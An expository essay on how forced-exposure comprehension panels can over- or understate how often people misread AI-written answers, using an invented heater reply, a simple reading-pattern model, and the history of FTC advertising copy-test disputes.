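# Forced Exposure and Natural Skimming in Comprehension Panels for AI Text

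## What a comprehension panel measures and what forced exposure means

A comprehension panel is a group of people who look at a text and then answer questions about what they took it to say. Advertising researchers have run such panels for decades, and regulators use them to help decide whether an advertisement misleads. Researchers now also run them on text written by language models.

Most panels use forced exposure, a design in which participants must look at the whole text because of an instruction, a timer, a repeated showing or an attention check. In natural reading, outside a panel, people decide what to read, how closely and when to stop. They often skim, reading quickly and skipping some of the text. A panel may therefore overestimate how well people understand AI text and miss many of the cases in which they misread it.

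Take an invented case. Someone owns a portable electric heater, the Norvik 200 (no such heater exists), and asks an AI assistant whether it is safe to leave it on overnight. The reply runs to about 120 words:

> Yes, you can safely leave the Norvik 200 running overnight. Its thermostat switches it off once the room reaches the temperature you set, and a tip-over sensor cuts the power if it falls. It needs a hard, level floor, at least a metre from curtains and bedding. On the low setting it draws about 0.7 kilowatts, so an eight-hour night uses at most 5.6 kilowatt-hours. Most people find it quiet enough for a bedroom. The advice about overnight use applies only to heaters made from March 2023 onwards. Earlier units have no tip-over sensor, and the manufacturer advises against leaving them on while you sleep. The manufacture date is on the label underneath.

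Even if every fact in the reply is correct, the opening sentence still gives the owner an unconditional yes, but the answer is no for an owner whose heater dates from 2021. The fourth paragraph contains a qualifier, which is a caveat, condition or correction that changes how a reader should understand another part of the text.

### From recruitment to a percentage

A researcher who wants to know what people take from an AI system's reply starts by recruiting participants, often through an online marketplace such as Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), a study of how people respond when an AI system declines a question, recruited 600 people in the United States on one day in February 2026 and paid each of them $2.94 for a session with a median length of about sixteen and a half minutes. Pressure to read closely begins at recruitment,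 because Prolific's *Submission Guidelines* tell participants to join a study only when they can give it their full attention and to read all the questions thoroughly.

Participants then see the instruction: "Please read the answer below carefully. You will then be asked some questions about it." Both sentences force exposure, and the second may well have the larger effect. In *EMTeC*, Bolliger, Haller and colleagues (2024) recorded the eye movements of 107 people reading machine-generated texts averaging about 87 words. They attached a multiple-choice question to each text so that participants would read properly rather than skim. That made sense for a study of eye movements, but a panel researcher who tests several texts in a row gets the same effect even if she doesn't want it, because after the first set of questions participants read the second text expecting more.

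The reply now appears on a separate page, where the continue button stays disabled for thirty seconds. This minimum time also forces exposure, but only weakly, because it keeps people on the page without making them read. Under an older version of Prolific's rules, researchers could not reject participants for spending too little time on a particular page, so anyone who wanted a minimum had to build it into the page.

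Participants then type a reply in their own words to an open question: "What does the answer say about leaving the heater on overnight?" The advantage of an open question is that it gives little away, but it depends on people being willing to write. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) at Google used a panel of 4,563 people to test whether text simplified by an AI model was easier to understand. In their pilot studies, many typed answers were too short to be useful, possibly because people on survey platforms gain by finishing quickly, so the researchers settled on multiple-choice questions.

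Some researchers then show the text a second time. Pechmann and Andrews describe this practice in *Copy Test Methods to Pretest Advertisements*. Copy tests are surveys in which people see an advertisement and report what it says or suggests. In tests for the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), participants see the advertisement with two others and answer an open question. The interviewer then asks them to read it again by itself, which gives them another chance to notice any line they missed, before asking narrower questions.

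The narrower, closed question in the heater panel is "According to the answer, is it safe to leave a Norvik 200 from 2021 running overnight?", with the options yes, no and not sure. The researcher has to decide whether the text stays on the screen during the question. If it does, a participant who skipped the fourth paragraph can scroll up, use the year 2021 to find the relevant date there, and answer correctly, in which case the panel has measured a successful search. In a pilot with long texts left in view, Guidroz and colleagues found that the task risked becoming a test of looking things up instead of comprehension, so they shortened the texts. In the main study they tested comprehension both with and without the text in view, and accuracy was up to about 9 percentage points lower when participants could no longer see it.

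Somewhere in the questionnaire there is also an attention check, a question whose only purpose is to catch people who are not reading. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* there were two, each telling participants to select "Completely agree", and the researchers removed anyone who failed either. Money can hang on these checks. Prolific lets researchers reject a submission, and so withhold payment, if the participant fails one check in a study of under five minutes or several in a longer one. (The "comprehension checks" in Prolific's *Why do you need checks in your study?* are something else. They come at the start, to establish whether people have understood the instructions, and failing them is never a ground for rejection.)

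The last step is scoring. If 18 of 100 participants answered yes to the closed question, the raw result is 18% misled. Some of those 18 would have said yes to anything, or already believed that modern heaters are safe, so a careful researcher gives a control group a version without the opening claim and subtracts that group's percentage of yes answers from the 18%.

### Exposure is a matter of degree

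Forced exposure is a matter of degree. At the natural end, someone opens a web page for another reason and happens to pass an AI-written box about heaters. The heater owner who typed the question has more reason to look, but may stop at the word "yes". A researcher can come fairly close to this with an incidental task, which gives participants their own reason to use the text, such as choosing a heater for a spare room, and tests their comprehension only afterwards. An ordinary survey page with a "next" button forces more exposure, and an instruction to read carefully, a timer and a threat to payment increase it further. At the forced end, participants have seen the text twice and can still see it while they answer.

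Even a strict design does not guarantee that participants read the text. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), online participants made decisions with help from an AI system that explained its suggestions, and in 44.8% of cases they spent less than five seconds on the explanation. The researchers also hid an instruction in an explanation, telling participants to choose a particular wrong option. Of the people who had passed a standard attention check, 87% failed this hidden one. That figure probably overstates how many people weren't reading, because the instruction contradicted both the data and the AI's suggestion, and some people may have seen it and chosen not to follow it. Still, passing an attention check in the questionnaire is poor evidence that someone read the text.

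Asking participants whether they read a text does not establish that they did. The FTC's *Putting Disclosures to the Test* (2016), a summary of a workshop on consumer notices, includes a study of the risk statement in an allergy drug advertisement. Eighty percent of participants said they had read at least half of the statement, but eye-tracking data indicated that most had not read it. "Forced exposure" is therefore best understood as a description of the study's design, and researchers have to measure participants' eye movements separately.

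Critics usually object that forced exposure lacks ecological validity, the extent to which a study's conditions match those in which the behaviour normally occurs. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems*, argue that psychologists use the term too loosely. Egon Brunswik, the psychologist who coined it, meant the correlation between a sensory cue and the object it stands for. The modern sense is closer to another of his ideas, that researchers should first specify the situations they want to generalise to and then sample tasks and materials from them. Holleman and colleagues want researchers to name the particular context they care about instead of appealing to "the real world" in general.

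Their advice fits comprehension panels well. Other researchers have proposed judging ecological validity separately for the materials, the task and the setting. The heater panel's materials are fully valid, since participants see exactly the words that a user would see. Its task and setting are less so, because participants don't need to decide about a heater tonight and they expect questions. The panel's validity also depends on which kind of natural reading it is meant to represent. A tired owner with a phone in one hand reads differently from a landlord checking the heaters in twelve flats, and a panel could match one of them much better than the other.

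### Correct understanding, misreading and no uptake

A participant can finish reading the reply with one of three outcomes. The first is understanding that newer units are safe overnight and older ones are not. The second is a misreading, which is a false belief about what the text says or implies, formed from reading it. An example is believing that the reply says every Norvik 200 is safe. The third is no uptake, where the participant looked at the page and took in something about kilowatts but has no belief either way about older heaters.

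The difference matters because the owner of a 2021 heater who misreads the reply feels reassured and goes to bed with the heater on. If he takes in nothing from it, he knows no more than he did before he asked, and may well check the label or ask again.

A panel that reports only the percentage of correct answers does not distinguish between these two people. In the Google study, participants who had the original, unsimplified text in view answered 44.3% of the five-option questions correctly. If nobody misread anything and everyone who lacked a belief guessed at random, then people understood the point in about 30% of cases and guessed in the other 70%, getting a fifth of those guesses right by luck. If nobody guessed, they understood the point in 44% of cases and misread it in 56%. The published score is consistent with both possibilities, so it can't be used to work out a rate of misreading,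 though it still supports the comparison between original and simplified text that Guidroz and colleagues wanted to make.

Safety engineers have long distinguished between failing to understand a symbol and misreading it dangerously. Under the ANSI Z535.3 standard, which the FTC summary describes, a safety symbol is acceptable if at least 85% of participants understand it correctly and no more than 5% make a "critical confusion", meaning a dangerous mistake. A symbol that 90% understand therefore fails if the other 10% dangerously misread it, while one that 86% understand passes if the rest are only baffled. An equivalent test for an AI answer would offer a "not sure" option and count each kind of wrong answer separately.

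Disbelief is also different from misunderstanding. An owner may understand the fourth paragraph perfectly but leave the old heater on because they decide that manufacturers are always overcautious. Another may understand the opening sentence but not trust a chatbot on fire safety. In the model of communication that Michael Wogalter presented at the FTC workshop, comprehension is a separate stage that comes before attitudes and beliefs. The question therefore has to be worded to test only comprehension. "According to the answer, is it safe?" does this, whereas "Is it safe?" also measures the participant's opinions about heaters and AI. Ratings of how accurate or satisfying an answer seems, which are common in studies of chatbots, do not show what people took the answer to mean.

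### Two claims about the bias

The most important figure here is the misled rate, the share of people shown a text who come away with a given misreading. The denominator includes people who read one line and left. Anyone who judges a text by the impression it leaves on ordinary readers needs this number, including consumer regulators assessing the "net impression" of an advertisement and developers of AI assistants. A fact-checker would find nothing wrong with the heater reply, but whether it misleads depends on how many people end up believing that an old heater is safe. If the only estimate comes from people who had to read to the end, the reply may look harmless when it is not.

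One criticism of forced exposure is that it overstates accuracy, because it leads more people to the fourth paragraph than would get there on their own. This is plausible but not true by definition, because panel members lack the owner's motive for reading. Guidroz and colleagues suspect that hurried, paid participants lowered the scores in every arm of their study. An owner worried about fire might read more closely than any panel member.

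The other claim is that forced reading understates misreading. People tend to treat it as the same claim turned round, and it would be if every participant either understood or misread. But there are three outcomes, and a person who drops out of "correct" can land in either of the others. Some invented figures, per 100 people who see a text, make this plain:

| | Correct | Misreading | No uptake |
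|---|---|---|---|
| Forced reading | 80 | 15 | 5 |
| Natural reading, case A | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Natural reading, case B | 50 | 10 | 40 |

In both cases forced reading overstates accuracy by 30 points. In case A it also misses 25 misled readers out of every 100, whereas in case B it overstates how much misreading there is.

The heater reply, as written, probably fits case A, because the line people are most likely to read is misleading without its qualifier. If the reply instead opened with the warning about older units and carelessly said in the fourth paragraph that "the Norvik 200 is safe all night", forced readers would all reach that remark, and some would take it to override the warning. Most skimmers would never see it, so it could not mislead them. The direction of the error therefore depends on which parts people skip and how those parts would have affected their beliefs.

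## When forced reading raises or lowers the measured rate of misreading

We can use a small model to work out when a forced-exposure panel reports too much or too little misreading. The model covers a text with two important passages, a claim that can mislead and a qualifier that corrects it. It groups people by reading pattern, meaning which parts of the text each person has read.

In the heater reply, the claim is the opening yes, and the qualifier is the sentence that limits the advice to heaters made from March 2023 onwards. Some owners read both, some read the yes but don't reach the date, and the rest miss both, perhaps because they skipped to the running costs or closed the reply.

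Let *a* be the share of people who read the claim and the qualifier, *b* the share who read only the claim, and *c* everyone else, so that a + b + c = 1. Let m₁ be the proportion who misread the text among people who read both passages, and m₂ the proportion among people who read only the claim. Someone who never read the claim cannot have got a false belief from it, so for now that group's proportion is zero. Under natural reading, the misled rate is then

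> a·m₁ + b·m₂

Forced exposure, if it works, moves everyone into the group that reads both passages, so the panel reports m₁. It understates misreading when the natural rate is higher than m₁, which happens when

> b·m₂ > (1 − a)·m₁

On the left are the people who misread the text after reading the claim alone. On the right are the people who would not have read both passages on their own, multiplied by the proportion of them who get it wrong even after the panel has made them read both. Since 1 − a is the same as b + c, a little algebra gives the size of the gap as well:

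> natural rate − forced rate = b·(m₂ − m₁) − c·m₁

Forced reading therefore prevents some mistakes by showing the qualifier to people who would have read only the claim, but it causes others by showing the claim to people who would have missed it at home. If everyone would read the claim anyway, c is zero and the panel understates misreading whenever the qualifier prevents any mistakes.

### Why people read a claim and miss its qualifier

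Research on skimming suggests that many people read a claim without its qualifier when the claim comes first. In *Text Skimming*, Duggan and Payne (2009) explain skimming as a form of satisficing, or settling for something good enough instead of looking for the best. On their account, a reader keeps a rough sense of how much she is learning from a paragraph. When the rate drops below some threshold, she jumps to the beginning of the next paragraph, so she starts most paragraphs but finishes few. The less time she has, the higher she sets the threshold.

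Students at the University of Manchester had a little over five minutes to read each magazine article of about 3,000 words. To finish, they would have had to read 600 words a minute, when a normal speed is about 225. In the experiment that used an eye tracker, skimmers spent more time per word on the first half of a paragraph than on the second half. They also spent more time on paragraphs near the top of a page and on pages near the start of the article. Leaving aside return visits, 28 of the 32 students went through the pages in order, which fits moving steadily forward and skipping text, rather than hunting around for the important parts.

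The paragraphs in those articles averaged about 107 words, nearly the length of the whole heater reply. The reply's claim is in the half that skimmers favour, and its qualifier is in the half they tend to abandon.

The comparison is limited because the students were trying to cover a long text against the clock and knew that a test was coming, whereas the heater owner has one question and can leave as soon as it seems settled. A model by López-Orozco, Guérin-Dugué and Lemaire comes closer to her situation. It predicts when people who are quickly judging whether a paragraph suits a given goal better than an earlier one will stop reading because they know enough to decide. The prediction depends on how many times the eye has come to rest so far and on how much the two paragraphs differ in relevance to the goal. The researchers compared the model with eye-tracking data from 22 people.

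Under both accounts, *b* is large for a reply that opens with "yes". They differ when a qualifier begins its own paragraph. A satisficing skimmer who jumps from one paragraph opening to the next will probably see it, while someone who stopped reading at the "yes" will not. Giving the qualifier its own paragraph may therefore help less in a short answer to a direct question than in a long article.

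### An early claim with a late qualifier

Suppose, with invented figures, that 95% of owners read the opening claim and 35% of those go on to read the qualifier. Then 33% of all owners read both passages and 62% read only the claim. Suppose also that 12% of people who read both misread the reply, compared with 60% of people who read only the claim.

| Reading pattern | Share of owners | Misreading | Correct | No uptake |
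|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim and qualifier | 33% | 12% | 80% | 8% |
| Claim only | 62% | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| Neither | 5% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| All owners, natural reading | 100% | 41% | 42% | 17% |

(The 25% who answer correctly without having seen the qualifier may know something about old heaters, or may have guessed.)

A forced panel measures the top row, so it puts misreading at 12% when the natural rate is about 41%. Accuracy drops from 80% in the panel to about 42% in use. Of the 38 points lost, 29 are misreading and only 9 are no uptake, so both criticisms of forced exposure hold for this text.

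The result doesn't depend much on the exact figures. If nine in ten of the owners who read the claim went on to the qualifier, instead of about one in three, the natural rate of misreading would still be 16%. With the original one in three, the panel would overstate misreading only if fewer than about 28% of owners read the claim at all.

A panel that enforces reading imperfectly would come closer to the natural rate of misreading than a strict one. If a fifth of the panel read the claim but still missed the qualifier, the measured rate would be about 22%. The panel's result alone wouldn't show how much closer it was to the natural rate.

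### A misleading remark deep in the text

Now suppose the assistant had written a much longer reply, with the remark "works on an extension lead" near the end and no qualifier after it. Of the people who read this remark, 40% conclude that any extension lead is safe overnight, but only 30% of the heater's owners read that far. These figures are invented too.

The reply has no qualifier, so anyone who reads the remark has read everything the reply says on the subject. In the model, a is 30%, b is zero and m₁ is 40%. The natural misled rate is 30% of 40%, or 12%. A forced panel reports 40% because it also makes the 70% of owners who would not have seen the remark read it.

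Forced reading can also reverse the ranking of two texts, so researchers cannot assume that its bias cancels out in comparisons. A developer who tested both replies in a forced panel would measure misreading rates of 12% for the reply with the late qualifier and 40% for the reply with the extension lead, and would sensibly start by repairing the second. In use, however, the first misleads 41% of owners and the second 12%. Comparisons are safer between two versions with the same layout and slightly different wording, since roughly the same people will read each part of both.

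### Which people to count

The misled rate counts everyone who was shown the text, but a researcher could instead count only the people who read the misleading passage. For the extension-lead remark, this raises the figure from 12% to 40%. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things.

The rate of misreading among all users measures how many people a text will mislead. A developer needs it to choose which reply to repair first, as does anyone estimating how many owners will leave an old heater on overnight. A writer rewording a sentence needs the rate among readers of the passage, which measures how misleading the sentence is to people who read it. If she used the rate among all users, she could improve her score by moving the bad sentence further down, where fewer people would see it, without making it any clearer.

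The rate among all users also goes out of date faster, because it changes when a developer redesigns the page or collapses long answers behind a button, even if the words stay the same.

A researcher who reports a forced panel's result as the rate "among readers" should say which passages they read. For the extension-lead remark, the panel measures the rate among people who read the remark, provided that the 30% who get that far are no more careful or knowledgeable than everyone else. For the early claim with the late qualifier, the panel's 12% applies only to people who read both the claim and the qualifier. Among all people who read the claim, the rate is 43%, slightly above the rate among all owners.

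Under the FTC's test for deception, a representation, omission or practice must be likely to mislead reasonable consumers "under the circumstances". This wording favours evidence from the conditions in which people ordinarily encounter a text, but it does not settle whether people who never read a given line should be included in the total when calculating the rate of misreading.

### Changing the model's assumptions

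The model is deliberately crude. Four of its simplifications could change the result, and they don't all push it the same way.

**Skimmers may understand less of what they do read.** Even people who read both passages may be more likely to misread them at home than in the panel, although we have assumed equal chances so far. In 2002, Ferreira and colleagues proposed that people usually process language only well enough for the task at hand, which they called good-enough processing. For example, someone who reads "While Ana dressed the baby played in the crib" may think that Ana dressed the baby, although the grammar rules that out.

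In *Good enough processing*, Frances (2024) found 531 works that cited the 2002 paper, but only 21 that tested its claims directly on healthy adults. She judged the evidence mixed and the theory, as it stands, too vague to disprove. The claim most relevant here, that people read more deeply when a task demands it, held up better than most. In *Underspecification of syntactic ambiguities*, Swets, Desmet and colleagues (2008) gave people sentences containing phrases such as "the maid of the princess who scratched herself in public", where either woman could have done the scratching. When people expected superficial questions, they read these sentences faster than unambiguous versions, apparently because they didn't try to work out who was meant. When they expected questions about the scratching, this advantage disappeared. Panel members also expect questions, unlike the heater owner.

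Skimming can affect individual words too. *The impact of skim reading and navigation when reading hyperlinks* (2020) used eye tracking to compare people who read web pages for comprehension with people who skimmed them, and found that the skimmers fully processed only the linked words. Someone who skims may therefore pay very little attention to a date in plain type, even if their eyes pass over it.

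Readers can also take in a qualifier without using it. In four experiments, Johar and Simmons (2000), in *The Use of Concurrent Disclosures to Correct Invalid Inferences*, made sure that people had registered a disclosure next to an advertising claim. People still used it to correct a false inference only under helpful conditions, such as having enough time, an explicit disclosure or an incentive to be accurate. If the same holds for AI answers, a hurried owner can read the date and still believe the yes.

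If, for these reasons, 36% of natural readers who see both passages misread the heater reply, instead of 12%, the natural rate rises from 41% to 49% and the panel underestimates misreading by more. Shallow reading could also weaken the impression the claim makes, leaving more people with no belief at all. But the proportion misled by the claim alone would have to fall from 60% to about 13% before the panel's 12% stopped being an underestimate, and that is hard to imagine for a claim as simple as "yes". For the extension-lead remark, the natural rate is already below the panel's, and a weaker impression lowers it further, so the panel overstates misreading by even more.

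**People may fill gaps from what they already believe.** An owner who reads only that the heater is "quiet enough for a bedroom" may assume that the reply recommends running it overnight. The model leaves out such misreadings because its misreading rate is zero for people who missed the claim.

The nearest evidence concerns sentences that people did read. Frances describes a series of experiments with German speakers on sentences like "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored". Participants often interpreted such sentences in a sensible way that the grammar does not allow, here that all head injuries deserve attention, and their world knowledge influenced the mistake. *Task Sensitivity in L2 English Speakers' Syntactic Processing* likewise describes shallow processing as fast but unreliable because it relies on general beliefs about the world. People could plausibly use the same beliefs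 to fill in whole passages that they skipped, but that goes beyond this evidence.

Gap-filling of this kind raises the natural rate more when more people missed the claim. If a fifth of those people form the false belief anyway, the rate rises by one point for the early claim and by fourteen points for the extension-lead remark, from 12% to 26%, which is still below the panel's 40%. The natural rate for the remark would exceed the panel's only if people who had missed it were more likely to hold the false belief than people who had read it. Prior beliefs can also prevent a false belief, since someone who distrusts old heaters may read the yes and silently add the missing condition.

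A control group deals with much of this. People who would not have read the claim hold the same beliefs whether or not the text includes it, so their contribution cancels out when a researcher subtracts the result for a version without the claim. The difference measures the misreading caused by the claim itself, and the correct value for these people is zero.

**Close reading can produce mistakes that skimming does not.** This is the most serious complication, because it can make a panel overstate misreading even when every user reads the claim. Johar (1995), in *Consumer Involvement and Deception from Implied Advertising Claims*, studied incomplete comparisons, such as a claim that a product "lasts longer" with no mention of what it is compared to. People who were highly involved in the advertisement tended to complete the comparison as they read, and so deceived themselves. In a second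 experiment, the claims had qualifications that were easy to overlook, and only the less involved people were misled.

Careful reading thus protected people against one kind of misleading text but exposed them to another. The late date in the heater reply resembles the overlooked qualification. If the reply had described the Norvik 200 as using "less power", a close reader might have concluded that it was cheaper to run than other heaters, while a skimmer might have concluded nothing. If everyone reads that line, but 30% of forced readers and 10% of natural readers draw this conclusion, the panel's measured rate is three times the natural rate. It is uncertain how often this happens in panels, because forced exposure does not necessarily make people involved. A participant can read every word as instructed and still not care enough about heaters to work out a comparison.

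Asking a question while the text is still in view can lower the measured rate of misreading, because it can send readers back to the text. Suppose a researcher lets people read the heater reply naturally, then asks about a unit from 2021 with the reply still in view. If half of those who had read only the claim go back and find the qualifier, the measured rate falls from 41% to about 26%, and the gap between natural and forced reading looks half as large as it is.

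Testing readers after the text is gone can instead overstate how often they misread it. Johar warns that less involved people may complete an advertisement's comparison only when the researcher asks about it, which makes it look as though the advertisement had deceived them. Skimmers may also tend to say yes. In two of their four experiments, Duggan and Payne found that students who had skimmed an article were more likely to answer "true" to both true and false statements than students who had read half of it at normal speed.

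Both tendencies inflate the natural rate, especially for a passage that few people read. If 15% of the owners who missed the remark answer yes to the question about extension leads, the measured rate rises from 12% to between 22% and 23%. Nearly half of the people recorded as misled would have had no belief about extension leads until the researcher asked.

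## Advertising surveys that make people look at the advertisement

Lawyers and advertising researchers were arguing about how much a forced-exposure survey proves long before anyone tested AI text. In the United States, much of the argument has been about the copy tests the FTC uses when it suspects that an advertisement is misleading.

### The FTC's copy test

Suppose a magazine advertisement for the Norvik 200 seems to promise that every unit is safe to leave on overnight. Under the procedure that Pechmann and Andrews describe, a research firm recruits about 200 likely buyers, usually in shopping malls in at least three parts of the country. Half of them see the advertisement. The other half, the control group, may see the same advertisement without the claim, a different advertisement for the same brand (as in the FTC's 1991 case against the food company Kraft), or no advertisement.

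Participants first see the advertisement among two others, which researchers call clutter, then read it again by itself before the questions become narrower. Only those who remember the advertisement and the brand after the first showing answer the open question. Closed questions come last, each with a "don't know" option. One is about something neither version mentions, such as whether the heater can also cool a room, and the yes answers show how many participants will agree to anything.

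In an invented example, if 38% of the first group and 11% of the control group answer that every unit is safe overnight, the net result is 27%. With 100 people in each group, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points either way. The subtraction does not remove the effect of forced exposure, because both groups had to look at the whole page. The 27% therefore estimates how the claim affects people who have read it.

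There is a good reason for the second showing. In their 1982 principles for copy testing, US advertising agencies told researchers to consider multiple exposures, and Pechmann and Andrews cite research suggesting that an advertisement generally has its impact after two or three. A regular magazine reader may well see the same advertisement in several issues. The owner who asks an AI assistant about her heater will probably read the reply once, so this reason mostly doesn't apply to AI answers.

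### Hiding the advertisement in a television programme

ARSgroup, a commercial firm that tests television advertisements, conceals what it is testing. It invites 400 to 1,000 people to a research facility, ostensibly to evaluate a television pilot. On arrival they choose from lists of brands the one in each category that they would most like to win, and some of them win it in a raffle. They then watch a programme with the test advertisement among several unrelated ones. Afterwards they choose again for a second raffle. The firm's raw score is the percentage who choose the advertised brand after the programme minus the percentage who chose it before.

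Nobody tells these viewers to attend to the advertisement, and they have another reason for watching, so the method is an early version of an incidental task. ARSgroup reports a correlation of 0.85 between its adjusted scores and the rates at which shoppers try new products. Outsiders cannot replicate this result because the firm does not disclose how it adjusts the raw score for a brand's market share.

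A bigger drawback for studying comprehension is that a viewer's choice of brand does not show what they understood. Someone who switches to a new soap may have understood the advertisement, misunderstood it, or only noticed the packet. ARSgroup telephones its participants three days later, but to measure whether they recall the advertisement. A comprehension researcher could use the same pilot programme and raffle, then ask people what they thought the advertisement said. The audience would still be captive, since nobody in the room can change the channel or go and do something else.

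Pechmann and Andrews list forced exposure, as part of an artificial viewing environment, among the main points of debate about copy testing. They write that researchers usually respond by adding clutter. This works fairly well for ARSgroup, whose advertisements compete with a whole programme, but less well for the FTC. Its two extra advertisements give participants something else to look at, but no reason to stop reading the heater page halfway down. The clutter is also gone by the time the interviewer asks the closed questions, and participants have just reread the page because she asked them to.

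They also worry that people who take copy tests online may talk to others or do something else at the same time. These distractions reduce the experimenter's control, but they also make participants more like ordinary readers. Researchers can take advantage of that only if they know which parts each participant read.

### How often people misunderstood what they had to watch

Around 1980, the American Association of Advertising Agencies paid for a large study by Jacob Jacoby and W. D. Hoyer of how often people misunderstand television. The association suspected that regulators were treating small amounts of ordinary human error as evidence of deception. *The Effect of Market Research Evidence in Deceptive Advertising Litigation* (Langton, 1990), a New Zealand thesis, describes the study and how critics responded.

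Jacoby and Hoyer recruited 2,700 people aged over 13 in shopping malls and showed each two thirty-second clips. The clips came from a set of sixty, which included commercials, public-interest advertisements and excerpts from programmes. After each clip and a few preliminary questions, viewers marked six statements as true or false, according to what the clip had stated or implied. On average they got 30% of the answers wrong, and only 3.5% of viewers got all twelve right.

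The 30% figure is hard to interpret because viewers had no "don't know" option. Even if nobody misunderstood anything, the figure would be 30% if viewers guessed at random on 60% of the answers. In addition, four of the six statements were false, so a viewer who agreed with all of them would have got two-thirds wrong.

In a later study of print, published in 1989, Jacoby and Hoyer added a "don't know" option. Interviewers visited 1,347 adults at home and asked them to read two full-page magazine advertisements and two editorial extracts. Of the answers, 63% were correct, 21% were wrong and 15% were "don't know". Jacoby and Hoyer concluded that the rate of misunderstanding might be as low as 21% or as high as 37%, depending on whether "don't know" answers count as misunderstanding. If misreading means forming a false belief, the lower figure is the relevant one. The "don't know" answers are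 closer to taking nothing in, which was evidently common even among people who had just read a page at an interviewer's request.

Jacoby and Hoyer said their television figure might be too high, for example because viewers had forgotten a clip or misunderstood the written statements. They also said it might be too low, because forced viewing with no surrounding programme may have made people unusually attentive. This was an early criticism, from researchers who had used the method themselves, that forced exposure understates misunderstanding.

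It is only partly convincing. A viewer at home who took in nothing from a commercial would have to guess at Jacoby and Hoyer's statements and get about half wrong. Inattention would therefore raise their measure from 30% towards 50% even if it caused no false beliefs. In the print study, inattention would mostly have led to more "don't know" answers.

Two replies appeared in 1982. Ford and Yalch thought the 30% was probably too high. They pointed to forgetting and guessing, and to more than sixty statements on which most viewers disagreed with the researchers about the right answer. They also criticized the "forced, single exposure procedure" as a reason to doubt that the results applied to practical questions. In Langton's account, they did not claim that forcing people to watch raised or lowered the figure, and they were at least as concerned that people had seen each clip only once and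 that many were outside its target audience.

Mizerski objected to the questions, not to forced viewing, which he had used himself in a study for the FTC. In that study, 190 people watched one commercial for a non-prescription drug. When he asked for the commercial's main point and any other messages it was meant to convey, 6% of viewers mentioned the implied claim that the FTC suspected of being deceptive. When he asked what the drug relieved, 16% mentioned it. When he read out a list of conditions and asked which ones the drug could relieve, 95% picked the condition in the implied claim. Up to 10% also picked conditions unrelated to the commercial.

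Jacoby and Hoyer replied that people always recognise more than they recall, and that Mizerski's last question measured what viewers believed about the drug instead of what they had been told in the commercial. In response to Ford and Yalch, they cited two other studies that had offered a "don't know" option and found even more misunderstanding. They added that previous exposure to a clip and experience with the product together explained less than 8% of the variation in their results. Nobody had compared forced viewing with ordinary viewing, so the exchange doesn't show how forced viewing affected the 30% figure.

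### Misunderstanding as a legal defence

Advertisers could use the 30% figure to defend themselves in court. In 1972, the FTC had found against the tyre company Firestone although only 15% of the people in a survey had taken the alleged false meaning from its advertising. An appeal court upheld the decision, reasoning that misleading 15% of buyers, or even 10%, was enough. But if people misunderstand 30% of everything they see on television, advertisers could argue that 15% is no worse than normal. By the same argument, if 40% of people misunderstood an advertisement, only the ten points above the normal 30% would count as deception.

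In *Consumer Miscomprehension as a Challenge to FTC Prosecutions of Deceptive Advertising*, Preston and Richards (1986) set out this argument and reject it. Preston had often testified for the FTC as an expert witness. They point out that misunderstanding is a mismatch between what someone believes and what the advertisement says, whereas deception is a mismatch between the belief and the product. If an advertisement calls a green heater blue, a reader who believes it has understood the advertisement but been deceived about the heater. Jacoby's group had not studied such cases because they had assumed that all their advertisements were accurate. Preston and Richards sorted 350 allegations from FTC decisions published between 1980 and 1984 and found that 49% concerned claims that the advertisement made explicitly.

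For the other half, where a true statement carries a false implication, they argue that misunderstanding is often what makes an advertisement deceptive. They also found that misunderstanding tended to favor the advertiser. In Preston's earlier data, people misunderstood about 20% of the statements where the error would hurt the advertiser and 65% of those where it would help.

Preston and Richards accept that some misunderstanding is unavoidable and propose to excuse only that part. They call misunderstanding "eradicable" if a competent writer could remove it by editing, and would set the legal benchmark at the level that remains when the wording is as simple as possible. They suspect this level is far below 30%, but have no measurement of it.

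Their test is attractive for AI text too, but the result would depend on how people read. In a forced panel, moving the heater reply's date restriction from the fourth paragraph to the first sentence might barely change the number of people who misread it, since everyone reaches the restriction anyway. Among people who stop reading at "yes", the same edit could prevent most of the mistakes. A benchmark based on forced exposure would therefore make misreadings caused by poor layout look unavoidable, though they are often the easiest for a writer to fix.

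### Why tribunals accept artificial viewing

Tribunals could also use tests based on natural viewing instead of forced viewing. In the tests that Burke Market Research ran for advertisers, people watched a commercial at home without knowing that anyone would ask about it. Within 24 hours, an interviewer telephoned and asked open questions of those who remembered it. According to Langton, most of the tests cited in FTC decisions used natural viewing. But Preston, whose 1987 review of the cases Langton draws on, concluded that artificial viewing produces better evidence.

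The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from a 1975 case about Dry Ban, an antiperspirant made by Bristol-Myers. One research firm showed the commercial to people in vans parked at shopping centres and questioned them immediately. Another also showed it in an artificial setting but questioned people the next day. A third inserted it into a programme broadcast in one city and telephoned people there within 24 hours. The company objected that sitting in a van was nothing like watching television. The administrative law judge, who hears an FTC case first, replied that the van might affect how much attention people paid but not whether the commercial could communicate an idea, so if it could do so in a van, it could also do so on network television. The judge found all three methods reasonably effective and thought immediate questioning was the best.

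This reasoning depends on the word "could". At the time, the FTC needed to show only that an advertisement had a capacity or tendency to deceive. A forced-exposure test is a good way of showing that, because people have to read a sentence before a researcher can tell whether it carries a false implication to them. Since 1983, however, the FTC has asked whether an advertisement is likely to mislead. Preston and Richards doubt that the change affects how researchers should measure deception. They are right if "likely" refers to people who have taken in the claim. If it refers to everyone who comes across the advertisement, researchers also have to measure attention, which a test in a van does not do.

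Forced exposure can be useful when parties disagree about what an advertisement means, as a case about frozen meals shows. Advertisements for Stouffer's Lean Cuisine told readers that the meals always contained less than one gram of sodium. The FTC alleged that this implied the meals were low in sodium, while Stouffer maintained that it had only claimed a reduction. Andrews and Maronick report in *Advertising Research Issues From FTC Versus Stouffer Foods Corporation* that 43% to 60% of participants in the FTC's copy test answered open questions by saying the meals were low in sodium. Only 5% to 14% gave an answer such as "lower" or "reduced". The judge gave less weight to Stouffer's own survey, which began with closed questions. The FTC ruled against the company in 1994.

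Settling that dispute did not require knowing how many magazine readers had noticed the sodium claim, but that number would matter a great deal to a regulator estimating how much harm the campaign did. Both Andrews and Maronick had worked for the FTC.

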